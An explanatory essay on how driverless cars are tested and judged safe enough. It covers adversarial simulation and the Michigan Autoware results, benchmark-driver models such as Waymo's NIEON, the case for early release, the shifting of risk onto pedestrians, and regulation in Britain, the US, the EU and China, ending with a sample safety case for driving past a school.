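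In one experiment, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps from the training data. The network then learned to make the tested car crash more often, while a network trained on all the data made no progress. Causing more crashes is useful for finding faults, but a network rewarded only for crashes might keep exploiting the same weakness. To measure a crash rate, Feng and colleagues instead rewarded the network for making the weighted estimate more precise.

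Each test of the method was a 400-metre drive on a simulated two-lane highway. In these tests, the car crashed about three times per 1,000 drives, compared with 1.6 times per 10 million in simulated natural traffic. The two rates agreed after the test results were weighted. The method needed 91,000 tests on average to reach a precision that took 190 million tests in simulated natural traffic.

The paper calls its estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results from simulated natural traffic, but they can still be wrong about real traffic. The trained road users were also all vehicles. To train simulated children the same way, researchers would need enough recordings of real children near roads to estimate how often they take each action.

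### The Michigan tests

Researchers at Michigan have since combined set scenarios and adversarial traffic in a procedure that independent examiners could run without access to the car's software (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). The competency test, like a human driving test, puts the car in set situations at several levels of difficulty. The driving test sends the car on whole trips through simulated traffic, some of which behaves dangerously on purpose, and estimates a crash rate by importance sampling.

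Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Part II*. They chose 14 competencies, covering crash types that account for 63.3 percent of reported crashes in one Michigan county. They used recordings of real traffic to set realistic values and to grade most cases by the braking or other manoeuvre required. They drew 783 cases and ran each three times. A collision in any run meant the car failed that competency.

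The car ran Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system that many researchers use. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies, including the one for pedestrians at a crosswalk, and failed the other eight. These are some of the results:

| Situation | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 150 | 0 |
| Pedestrian steps out where there is no crosswalk | 99 | 78 |
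| Vehicle cuts in from the next lane | 108 | 0 |
| Oncoming vehicle strays into the car's lane | 153 | 109 |
| Vehicle turns left across the car's path | 297 | 165 |

The simulator gave the software everyone's true position, so poor detection can't explain the difference between the two pedestrian results. The car also had room to stop. It was travelling at about 11 mph, and a machine that reacts in half a second and brakes hard on a dry road can stop from that speed in about four metres. Every pedestrian the car hit had started to cross at least 6.6 metres ahead. When Autoware braked, it started one to three seconds after the pedestrian stepped out, and often braked too gently. It gave way in only six of the 99 runs. In the other 15 runs without a collision, it got past before the pedestrian reached its path.

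A pass would be less convincing than a failure this clear. The researchers say a car that passes every case has shown the competency at a stated level of confidence, here 95 percent, but that figure assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. Autoware's results cast doubt on that assumption. In one case with a right-turning vehicle, it failed to brake and crashed in the first run, then braked and avoided a collision in the other two, although all three runs started almost identically.

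The competency test also gives a car little credit for approaching slowly. Liu and colleagues exclude cases that no car could handle at the tested car's normal speed. If that speed is 25 mph, the test would leave out a child who steps out six metres ahead, because the car would hit the child, even though at 15 mph it could stop with moderate braking. The test's pedestrians also walk along the roadside in view before they cross, so it doesn't cover a child hidden by parked cars.

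The driving test can account for speed because it covers the whole trip, not only what happens once there is danger. Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated copy of Mcity's track and crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles. The researchers put the human rate at 3 crashes per million miles, about 1,000 times lower. But they describe the background traffic as vehicles only, so the result doesn't estimate how often Autoware would hit pedestrians.

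The method also looks for danger where a human-like driver would be likely to crash. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 21 of the 27 easiest runs without a crosswalk, though a human driver would normally handle these. If the driving test had included pedestrians, it wouldn't necessarily have made such easy cases more common than in ordinary traffic, so it might have needed many more miles to find the fault.

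### Why the result does not describe robotaxis

Autoware is a shared research platform, and Liu and colleagues accept that it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Judging by the crash records, the gap seems very large. Autoware's simulated rate of three crashes per 1,000 miles equals 3,000 per million, whereas Waymo reported fewer than six per million in 2026. The counting rules differ, since the simulator counts every contact, but that could hardly account for a factor of 500.

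Liu and colleagues also track-tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, a commercial driver-assistance system. It passed all ten cases, including five in which a child dummy crossed where there was no crosswalk. Those five passes are weak evidence of safety. If the five cases had been a random sample of such crossings, a car that failed 45 percent of the time would still have had a 5 percent chance of passing them all. The researchers present the runs as a demonstration that their method works on a track, not as a full assessment of the car.

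### Situations nobody thought to test

Scenario tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. A car can pass them and still cause harm in a situation its design can't handle, even when nothing in it has broken. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers this kind of harm. Uber's test car in Tempe had such a design limit, because its software could not properly predict the movement of a person crossing outside a crosswalk, even when it worked as written.

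The standard classifies situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. An "unknown unsafe" situation is one that the developer hasn't identified and in which the car could cause harm (the 2022 text uses "hazardous" instead of "unsafe"). Testing reveals some of these situations, and engineers can then change the car to handle them safely or restrict its operating domain to avoid them. Nobody can count the ones that remain unknown, so the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

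The Michigan driving test searches for such situations. In a small roundabout, Autoware sometimes got stuck after replanning its path around a vehicle, but only when the two were in particular positions. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of an intersection for a vehicle facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic signals. The testers had not known about this limitation, though Autoware's manual already listed it.

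To judge how much remains unknown, testers can track how often they still meet something new. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, turns this into an estimate:

chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total encounters

If a company sorts 10,000 encounters with pedestrians into kinds and 20 kinds turn up only once, about one in 500 future encounters will be of a kind it has never seen. The estimate applies only to similar streets, and it depends on how finely the company divides encounters into kinds. It doesn't show how many of the new kinds would be dangerous.

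A falling number of surprises is encouraging, but less so if the remaining ones come from many rare faults. Ten faults that each appear once per 100,000 miles cause one failure every 10,000 miles, and so do 1,000 faults that each appear once per 10 million miles. Fixing ten faults eliminates all the failures in the first case but only 1 percent of them in the second. Philip Koopman has warned about this "heavy tail" of rare problems since at least 2018. With a heavy tail, a company can fix every fault it finds for years without making its cars much safer.

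### Giving the car false information

Testers can also make a known situation harder by deliberately breaking something, which is called fault injection. They might delete a child from the car's list of detected objects for half a second just as she steps into the road. If she is 12 metres ahead of a car doing 25 mph, and the car normally reacts in half a second, the extra delay raises the impact speed from 11 to about 24 mph. The test shows how much the car depends on detecting her immediately, and whether it was going slowly enough in case it detected her late.

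Nascimento and colleagues used their simulated intersection to measure how different faults affected the odds of a collision with the cross traffic. Overall, the odds were 3.1 times as high with false information as without it. They were 5.2 times as high with missed vehicles, 4.9 times with blind regions, 2.2 times with phantom vehicles, and 1.8 times with a delay of about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds. In that setting, at least, failing to detect real vehicles was much more dangerous than reacting to phantom ones.

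Those ratios depend on how often the researchers injected each fault, with probabilities from 1 to 50 percent. To estimate a crash rate on the road, testers would have to weight each result by how often the fault occurs in a real car, just as they weight the case of the child by how often it occurs. The study also used a deliberately simple controller that looked for gaps in traffic, so the faults might rank differently in a commercial system.

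### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers build a conventional simulator from three-dimensional models and rules of behaviour. A learned world model is a neural network, trained on recordings of real driving, that generates what the car's sensors would pick up next depending on what the car does. In 2025 NVIDIA released a family of these models called Cosmos, and Wayve introduced GAIA-2. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates both camera images and lidar data.

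World models are especially useful for testing end-to-end systems, where testers have to alter the sensor data itself. An engineer could take a recording of a quiet street, add a child between two parked cars and see how the driving system responds. Liu and colleagues suggest using Cosmos to add realistic sensor data to their own tests, but say more research is needed before such tools close the gap between simulation and reality.

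A world model's video can look convincing and still be a poor test, because world models, like end-to-end driving models, learn from recordings that contain few emergencies. The model might make the child hesitate as most people do, or blur her into the background, so the tested car would be responding to something that doesn't happen on real streets. Importance sampling also needs the probability of each event in real traffic, which a network that generates plausible video doesn't automatically supply. Testers can therefore use such a network more easily to find failures than to estimate how often they will happen.

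### What counts as validating a simulator

A simulator can be accurate enough for one purpose and not for another, so each part of it needs its own check. To check the simulated sensors, testers can photograph a dummy on a real street, recreate the scene in the simulator and compare how often the detector misses the dummy in each. To check the simulated car, they can run the same case on a track and in simulation and compare where the car brakes and stops. Liu and colleagues drove a real car running Autoware around Mcity among virtual vehicles and saw crashes like those in the simulator. But they again gave the car the other vehicles' positions directly, so the comparison didn't test its sensors or detection software.

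Checking the simulated people is harder. In the Michigan simulator, human-driven vehicles crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. Some agreement was guaranteed, because Liu and colleagues had repeatedly adjusted how often simulated drivers make each kind of mistake until the pattern of crashes matched real statistics. They also had no local measurements of speeds and waiting times to compare with those in the simulation. A stronger check would be to tune the model on one city's crashes and test how well it predicts another's.

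The most convincing way to check a simulator is to use it to predict an automated fleet's crash rate before the fleet drives. A company would fix the software version, streets and hours, record its forecast where it couldn't change it later, and compare the forecast with the actual crash rate. The Michigan study doesn't do this for Autoware, and Waymo's Safety Impact page gives crash counts without an earlier forecast from simulation.

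Even a good forecast would be hard to confirm from crashes alone. Waymo's cars had about two pedestrian injury crashes in the 51 million miles they drove between April and June 2026. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of two runs from 0.2 to 7.2, so forecasts of one crash and of seven would both have fitted the result. The company could test its simulator much sooner by also forecasting more common events, such as how often its cars brake hard for a pedestrian. If it predicted 400 of these and recorded 800, chance could not explain the difference, and it would have good reason to doubt the simulator's injury forecast too.

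## How safe is safe enough, and compared with which driver?

Somebody has to decide which crash records and test results are good enough. Many people would say that a driverless car has to be safer than a human driver. How strict that standard is depends heavily on which driver is meant, because human drivers include both drunk teenagers and driving instructors.

Suppose a driverless car is passing a school at drop-off time, travelling at the 25 mph speed limit, when a child runs out from between parked vehicles 12 metres ahead. The table compares the car with several human drivers on the same dry road.

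| Driver | Approach speed | Time before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | 25 mph | 0.5 s | Hits her at 11 mph |
| Surprised human | 25 mph | 1.5 s | Hits her at 25 mph |
| Human who slowed down but is still surprised | 15 mph | 1.5 s | Hits her at 8.5 mph |
| Human who slowed down and expects children | 15 mph | 0.75 s | Stops 4 m short |

The last row uses a response time for expected events from a much-cited review by Marc Green (2000), who put the response time for a complete surprise at 1.5 seconds. The car reacts faster than all three human drivers but does worse than the two who slowed down.

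### Four standards

The most common standard, which engineers call a positive risk balance, requires a fleet to be safer than the average driver. It compares crash rates, so a single collision can't settle whether a fleet meets it. A fleet could hit every child who runs into the road and still pass, as long as it prevented enough other crashes.

A stricter standard requires the car to be as safe as a careful and competent driver. Such a driver would slow down outside a school, so the car in the example fails.

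UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, contains a more precise model of a skilled driver. The model helps determine which collisions a system should be able to avoid when another vehicle cuts in. The model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, another 0.75 seconds to start braking and a further 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g. At 25 mph a car covers 12.9 metres in the first 1.15 seconds, so this driver would reach the child before starting to brake. By that measure the collision was unavoidable, so the driverless car passes.

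The regulation was written for motorways, so it can't fairly be blamed for failing to protect children near schools. In its pedestrian test, the pedestrian is in plain view and crosses at no more than 5 km/h, a walking pace. Copying the model into rules for city streets would be a mistake. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues also object to fixed response times in general, because people respond faster or slower depending on how a situation develops.

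The last standard is the absence of unreasonable risk. Engineering standards define an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable in the circumstances according to society's moral values. Scanlon and colleagues say this standard tests individual events or hazards, whereas a positive risk balance tests the whole system. Slowing to 15 mph for the 100 metres outside the school would have delayed the car by about six seconds, so the risk of hitting the child at 11 mph looks unreasonable. The standard handles this example well, but sensible people can disagree about what is reasonable, and a company can't calculate the answer in advance.

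### The standard Britain has chosen

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for judging human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*.

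The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The paper proposes the lowest standard the Act allows, which is being as safe as careful and competent drivers. The department gives three main reasons for not going higher: nobody has defined a higher standard or found a way to measure one, a higher standard could delay cars that would prevent injuries, and it would go beyond a draft UN regulation on automated driving systems that also refers to a "competent and careful" driver. If countries adopt that regulation, it should take effect in early 2027.

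The Law Commissions, which review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had earlier consulted on three options: the average driver, the careful and competent driver, and a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault. The third has the same weakness as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, since a car that hit a child would still pass if people blamed the child. Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer.

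The draft contains ten principles. A car should predict hazards and act on them early, adapt to road and weather conditions, and take particular care around the people most at risk, including children. A company that compares its car with human drivers should use unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers as the benchmark, and data from comparable places. The location of the data matters because nearly all the evidence from large driverless fleets comes from the United States and China.

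The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to test one for some years, and collision statistics will be available only after ministers have authorised a car. Given how many miles it takes to measure deaths, this is a reasonable objection to using a target for authorisation, but a weaker one to using it later, when a fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.

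Instead, the department relies on behaviour that examiners can test. It expects automated vehicles as a group to be as safe as careful and competent drivers if each vehicle behaves as those drivers do. They may not be, because a machine can handle every tested situation and still fail in a rare one, while a human who passes a driving test has probably also learned to deal with situations outside it. The open-source system that the Michigan researchers tested stopped for every pedestrian at a crosswalk but hit most of those who stepped out elsewhere. The yearly review of the cars' performance that the Act requires is therefore an important safeguard.

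The phrase is also vague. The Dutch vehicle authority defines it more concretely for lane-keeping systems, as a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British examiners and vehicle-approval officials have drawn up their own list of skills for automated vehicles.

According to BIBA (2026), which represents insurance brokers, the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027. The draft could change until then.

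### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has turned a similar idea into software. Its model driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Scanlon and colleagues point out that no such person exists, because everyone looks away from the road sometimes.

The model first calculates when the driver would respond. Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, base this on surprise. A driver starts with an expectation, such as that the road ahead will stay clear, and gives it up as evidence builds against it. Analysts mark the moment when the surprising event begins and the moment when it has become clear. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and

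response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The researchers estimate the intercept and the slope from recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers were looking at the danger. The model responds quickly if a child runs into the road, because the evidence builds quickly, and takes longer if she wanders towards the kerb while looking at a friend.

Once the model responds, its deceleration increases by 30 metres per second squared every second, up to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared. Waymo tries braking in a straight line, while swerving left and while swerving right, and uses whichever works best. The model is therefore harder to beat than a real driver, who has to choose one without knowing how it will turn out.

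Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced one of the human drivers in each reconstructed crash with Waymo's software. In 36 simulations, the software was responding to somebody else's surprising move and had some chance of avoiding the crash. It avoided 20 of these crashes without any emergency manoeuvre, for example by slowing down early. In the other 16, the software avoided 12 collisions and the model avoided 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and the model by 84 percent.

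These results provide little evidence about pedestrians, because both drivers avoided every collision in the seven emergencies that involved pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches. All six of the model's crashes were with vehicles turning left. The results also show that the model would be a good driver, but not that attentive people would have done the same in those crashes.

Waymo uses the NIEON model as a pass mark before it releases software. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains that the software must do at least as well as the model in each group of similar scenarios, both in the number of collisions and in the number that risk serious injury. Grouping the scenarios prevents good results with vehicles from hiding bad ones with pedestrians. The model responds faster in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists,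 which makes it harder to match. A collision with an adult pedestrian counts as risking serious injury if the estimated chance of such injury is at least 10 percent, but for a child the threshold is 1.5 percent.

### Reaction without caution

NIEON starts from the car's own speed and position when the danger appears, as in Waymo's analysis of the Santa Monica collision, so it tests how the car reacts but not how cautiously the car was driving beforehand.

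In the school example, suppose the modeled driver takes 0.8 seconds to respond. Approaching at 25 mph, as the car did, the modeled driver would hit the child at about 22 mph. The car hit her at 11 mph, so it clearly passes. If both had approached at 20 mph, the car would have stopped in time, while the modeled driver would have hit her at about 10 mph. The car passes at either speed, although it avoids hitting the child only at 20 mph.

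Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and their results show how much it matters. Waymo's software avoided 20 crashes through ordinary caution, which the model copies, and only 12 through emergency manoeuvres. In one simulation, the risk of serious injury was higher with the model than with the real driver, because the model copied the software in driving at the speed limit and the real driver had been going slightly slower.

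Waymo's newer model, ReD ("Reference Driver"), is meant to represent anticipation as well. It keeps revising its predictions and its plan as events unfold. The research behind it comes from Waymo and Delft University of Technology. In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) compared their model with human data in three situations: a vehicle ahead braked, an oncoming vehicle strayed into the driver's lane, or a vehicle turned into the driver's path at an intersection. They adjusted the model by hand to fit the first two, then tested it on the third without further changes. In that third situation, its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

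This is better evidence than the Chandler study that a model behaves like a person. However, none of the three situations involved a pedestrian, and all three mainly tested how drivers respond once another vehicle has caused a conflict. Waymo's claim about anticipation needs a separate test, such as one measuring how much drivers slow down beside parked cars when children are nearby.

A realistic model also reproduces human failures. When the oncoming vehicle headed straight for the driver, most of the people in the simulator crashed, and so did the model in 82 percent of runs. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many manoeuvres, it crashed in 52 percent. A regulator who wants to know what a person would have done should use the first version. But if a machine can easily consider more options than a person can, it's hard to see why a regulator should accept a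 crash merely because a human would have crashed too.

### The argument for releasing cars early

A high standard also has a drawback, because people continue to die in crashes with human drivers while developers try to meet it. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report making this argument, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared releasing automated cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. They ran hundreds of scenarios with different assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of them in the short term and in all of them in the long term, with a difference of more than half a million lives in some.

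Suppose, to simplify, that automated cars take over a tenth of American driving, in which human drivers would cause about 4,000 deaths a year. The automated cars cause 10 percent fewer deaths than human drivers would in the first year, 20 percent fewer in the second, and so on up to 90 percent fewer in the ninth. They prevent 400 deaths in the first year, 800 in the second and 3,200 in the eighth. A country that waits until the ninth year to allow them would miss the chance to prevent 14,400 deaths over the first eight years.

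Most of that total comes from the assumed improvement after release. If the cars stayed 10 percent safer than human drivers, early release would save only 3,200 lives over the eight years. But if the first version were 10 percent more dangerous than human drivers and the cars then improved at the same pace, early release would still save about 14,000 lives over ten years.

In practice, regulators also could not confirm the starting point, a fleet that causes 10 percent fewer deaths, before acting on it. Confirming it takes roughly 50 billion miles of driving. Waymo would need almost 250 years to cover that distance at its spring 2026 pace, whereas a fleet doing a tenth of American driving would need about two months.

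Early release could also save fewer lives than waiting if the public lost confidence. Suppose the cars in the simplified version drive for two years and save 1,200 lives, then a terrible crash leads to a ten-year ban. A country that waited for cars that were 90 percent safer would have them from the ninth year, and would save 14,400 lives by the time the ban ended. So far, the evidence for such a loss of confidence is weak. General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis about 14 months after the San Francisco crash, but Waymo kept expanding.

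Kalra and Groves make a strong case against waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect, but their case supports less strongly releasing a car everywhere as soon as it is slightly safer than the average human driver. A company can start in places where the evidence of safety is good and have its cars drive slowly past schools, while keeping most of the benefits.

### When deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise

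Driverless cars may also kill different people from those human drivers would have killed. Imagine a city where driverless cars replace human drivers and yearly deaths change as follows.

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 20 | 67% fewer |
| Pedestrians | 40 | 50 | 25% more |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 30% fewer |

This could happen if the cars rarely hit other vehicles but were poor at detecting people at night. It could also happen if they were safer for pedestrians per mile but cheap rides led to more driving. If each mile became 20 percent less dangerous to people on foot and driving increased by 56 percent, pedestrian deaths would rise from 40 to 50.

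The fleet is safer than the average driver, and 30 fewer people die each year. But passengers get the rides and most of the safety benefit, while pedestrians face more danger and may get nothing in return. The rise in pedestrian deaths would also be easy to miss in a single year. Chance alone moves a yearly count of 40 up or down by about six, so one year with 50 deaths might be bad luck. Over four years, 200 deaths where the city expected 160 would be much harder to attribute to chance.

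The trade leaves most people better off if, as its defenders argue, nearly everyone is sometimes a passenger and sometimes a pedestrian. But a child who walks to school every day doesn't come out ahead, and neither does someone who can't afford the rides. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that automated vehicles redistribute risk as well as removing it. In 2017, a German government ethics commission required automated driving to reduce harm overall, but also said that those who create the risks of travel must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

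The Department for Transport says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users. The draft principle is weaker, since it rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group and doesn't define the word. A 25 percent rise in pedestrian deaths would surely count, but a 3 percent rise might not. A clearer rule would allow no increase in risk to any group, with pedestrians, cyclists and children counted separately where there is enough data.

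Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes so far is larger for pedestrians than overall, the opposite of the pattern in the imaginary city. This is good evidence that driverless cars don't have to shift risk onto pedestrians.

### Koopman's extra conditions

Koopman has argued for years, including in his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* and in later work with the law professor William Widen, that a lower average risk is necessary but not sufficient. He says companies should also avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, keep their cars from driving negligently, and follow the industry's own safety standards.

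The condition about negligence is based on how the law treats people. If a driver with a 30-year safety record speeds past a school and hits a child, a court doesn't excuse the driver because their earlier care may have saved lives. Koopman thinks a company should be held to the same duty of care each time its car drives. This would also address faults that a good average safety record could hide, such as failing to stop for school buses.

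A supporter of early release could object that each added condition may delay a car that would save lives. This objection is strongest against the condition about industry standards, since a company could have a safe car and incomplete paperwork. But until a fleet has driven billions of miles, its average death rate is too uncertain to rely on alone, and sound engineering is one of the few other reasons to trust the cars. The conditions on negligence and vulnerable people are easier to defend, because a company can often meet them by changing how its cars drive in particular places, without withdrawing the whole fleet.

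Some campaigners think that comparing machines with human drivers sets too low a standard. Streetsblog USA calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard and prefers a comparison with public transport, citing an estimate that drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. That comparison matters when a city is choosing between spending on buses and making room for robotaxis, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular car may replace a taxi driver.

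### What people say they want

People generally demand more from a machine than from a human driver. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Respondents tolerated self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about 100 times lower than the current one.

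Waymo's estimated rate of pedestrian injuries is about one-thirteenth that of human drivers, which would satisfy the first demand but not the second. The comparison is loose because survey respondents may not have a clear sense of what "100 times safer" means, and because Waymo can't yet give a similar figure for deaths.

In studies of more than 4,000 people, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) found one reason for such high demands. Most drivers believe they are better than average, so a car that is only safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Research for the British government fits this explanation. People in six workshops moderately supported the careful and competent standard, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it meant driving better than the average driver. They also found the phrase ambiguous,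 and one participant suggested the advanced driving exam as a benchmark.

Surveys show that many people fear self-driving vehicles. In early 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA found that 13 percent of US drivers would trust one enough to ride in it, while about 60 percent were afraid to. Pollsters less often ask people how they would feel as pedestrians, but in a 2018 AAA survey, 63 percent of American adults said they would feel less safe walking or cycling on a road with self-driving vehicles.

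These answers show how people feel about driverless cars, but not how safe the cars are. Between late 2017 and the spring of 2018, the share of American drivers who told AAA that they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63 to 73 percent. In between, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Her death revealed serious faults at Uber but very little about other companies' cars. Opinion can also change with how the cars are described. A British survey by DG Cities, which the Department for Transport cites, found that messages about a vehicle's safety features worked better than messages about human error.

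Public attitudes still matter to a regulator because they can show which risks people object to most and whether they would accept a standard as fair. DG Cities found that setting the standard above that of a careful and competent driver could significantly increase public support. But a regulator who relaxed the rules because riders felt comfortable would be relying on what Jacovi and colleagues call unwarranted trust.

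Experience seems to make people more positive. Praveena Penmetsa and colleagues (2019) analysed a survey of pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, where several companies were testing automated cars. Those who had encountered the cars expected greater safety benefits than those who had not. However, the survey was voluntary, and people already interested in the technology may have been more likely to notice the cars. In an experiment, Zhigang Xu and colleagues (2018) avoided part of this problem by measuring the trust of the same 300 Chinese students before and after they rode in an automated car. The students trusted the car more after the ride.

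Even hundreds of pleasant rides are little evidence that a driverless car is safe. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers injure a pedestrian about once every 2.9 million miles. Someone who rode five miles a day would take almost 1,600 years to cover that distance, so a driverless car could injure pedestrians ten times as often as human drivers do and most of its regular passengers would never learn this from their own rides.

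## Who decides, and how is trust limited or withdrawn?

Riders can't tell from their own trips whether a driverless car is safe, so public officials have to judge it for them. American states decide whether and where the cars may drive, and the federal government can make a company correct a defect. The European Union and China check more before a car reaches the road. But companies keep changing the software, so the initial decision doesn't stay reliable for long. Two faults in Waymo's cars, one around school buses and one in freeway work zones, were found after officials had let the cars drive. In both cases, incidents continued after Waymo updated the software to stop them.

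### Permission in California

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a human driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which lets the public use the cars. A company that applies for deployment has to define its operating domain and certify that its cars can obey traffic law there. The company also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides.

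The California DMV can withdraw a company's permission to run driverless cars partly or entirely. In August 2023, after a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet in San Francisco. That October, after a Cruise car dragged a woman along the road, it suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from freeways but let the company continue on other streets.

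Cities and school districts have much less power. Texas law stops cities from regulating driverless cars, so the Austin school district could only ask Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children travelled to and from school.

### What federal law can do

Under US federal law, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none tests whether an automated driving system can drive. A company needs NHTSA's permission only if its vehicle departs from the standards, as Zoox's does because it has no steering wheel.

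NHTSA therefore acts mostly after something has gone wrong. Its 2021 order requires companies to report crashes, and to report serious ones quickly. After the collision in Santa Monica, Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. But companies don't have to report a car that passes a loading school bus or drives between cones into a closed lane unless there is a crash. Waymo's cars had both faults, and the crash reports would have included almost nothing about either.

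A defect investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA looks for similar incidents and sends the company questions. If NHTSA finds a defect that creates an unreasonable risk, it can order a recall, though most companies recall their vehicles before it does. Driverless cars may not need to go to a garage for a recall. Waymo, for example, had already updated every affected car when it filed its school-bus recall. The filing still put the cause and the date of the repair on the public record. If incidents continue after that date, NHTSA can open a recall query to find out whether the repair worked.

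A company can also restrict the conditions in which its cars drive while it works on a repair. After Waymo's cars drove into standing water, the company tightened their weather limits and updated their maps by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. The agency told Waymo to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy. The temporary limits don't seem to have been enough. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

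The House of Representatives passed a bill specifically for driverless cars in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. A new bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, went before a House subcommittee in February. It would require companies to prepare a safety case, and would let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from federal safety standards, instead of 2,500.

### Approval before release

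In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. Rules adopted in 2022 extended this to fully automated vehicles. The authority audits how the manufacturer manages safety, examines its documents and has the vehicle tested. After approval, the manufacturer has to report serious incidents. As adopted, the rules allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Where the vehicle may drive is a separate decision. In Germany, for example, a regional authority has to approve the operating area.

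A draft United Nations regulation would apply a similar approach more widely. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum that adopts such regulations, which planned to vote in June. Britain's consultation paper that month still described it as a draft. The regulation would require a manufacturer to write a safety case, pass track and road tests, and monitor its cars in use. Countries that belong to a 1958 agreement, including most of Europe and Japan, would accept each other's approvals. The United States and China don't belong to the agreement, so the regulation would not determine which driverless cars may operate in San Francisco or Wuhan.

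In China, the industry ministry decides which automated models may use public roads, and cities license robotaxi services within set areas. In December 2025 the ministry conditionally approved two Level 3 cars, one for speeds up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Officials can widen these permissions gradually by adding roads or raising the speed limit. But without public crash records, outsiders can't easily check whether the evidence supported each step.

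Approval before release would not necessarily have caught Waymo's school-bus fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. An examiner who tested the cars that July would have tested earlier software, which did wait for school buses. Approval can address faults introduced by updates only if it covers the updates too, and that requires examiners to know which earlier evidence an update has put in doubt.

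### A safety case for driving past a school

A safety case sets out that evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants and oil platforms long before driverless cars. The argument starts with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong. For a school, the claim could be that the car does not expose children to unreasonable risk within two blocks of the building at drop-off and pick-up times. The argument then divides the claim into parts, each with its own evidence.

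| Part of the argument | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car knows when children are likely to be about | School maps and timetables, and tests of how it responds to crossing guards and groups of children | Children cross beyond the mapped zone, or the school changes its hours |
| It drives slowly enough for a child it cannot see | Recorded speeds past parked and queuing vehicles | The speeds follow the posted limit even where the gaps are narrow |
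| It detects children in time | Miss rates for children alone, including partly hidden ones | Most of the test images show adults |
| It stops for a loading bus and stays stopped | Staged tests, and video from cameras on school buses | A car with the current software passes a bus |
| The company finds out when the car fails | Comparison of its own records with the school district's | The district has video of violations that the company missed |

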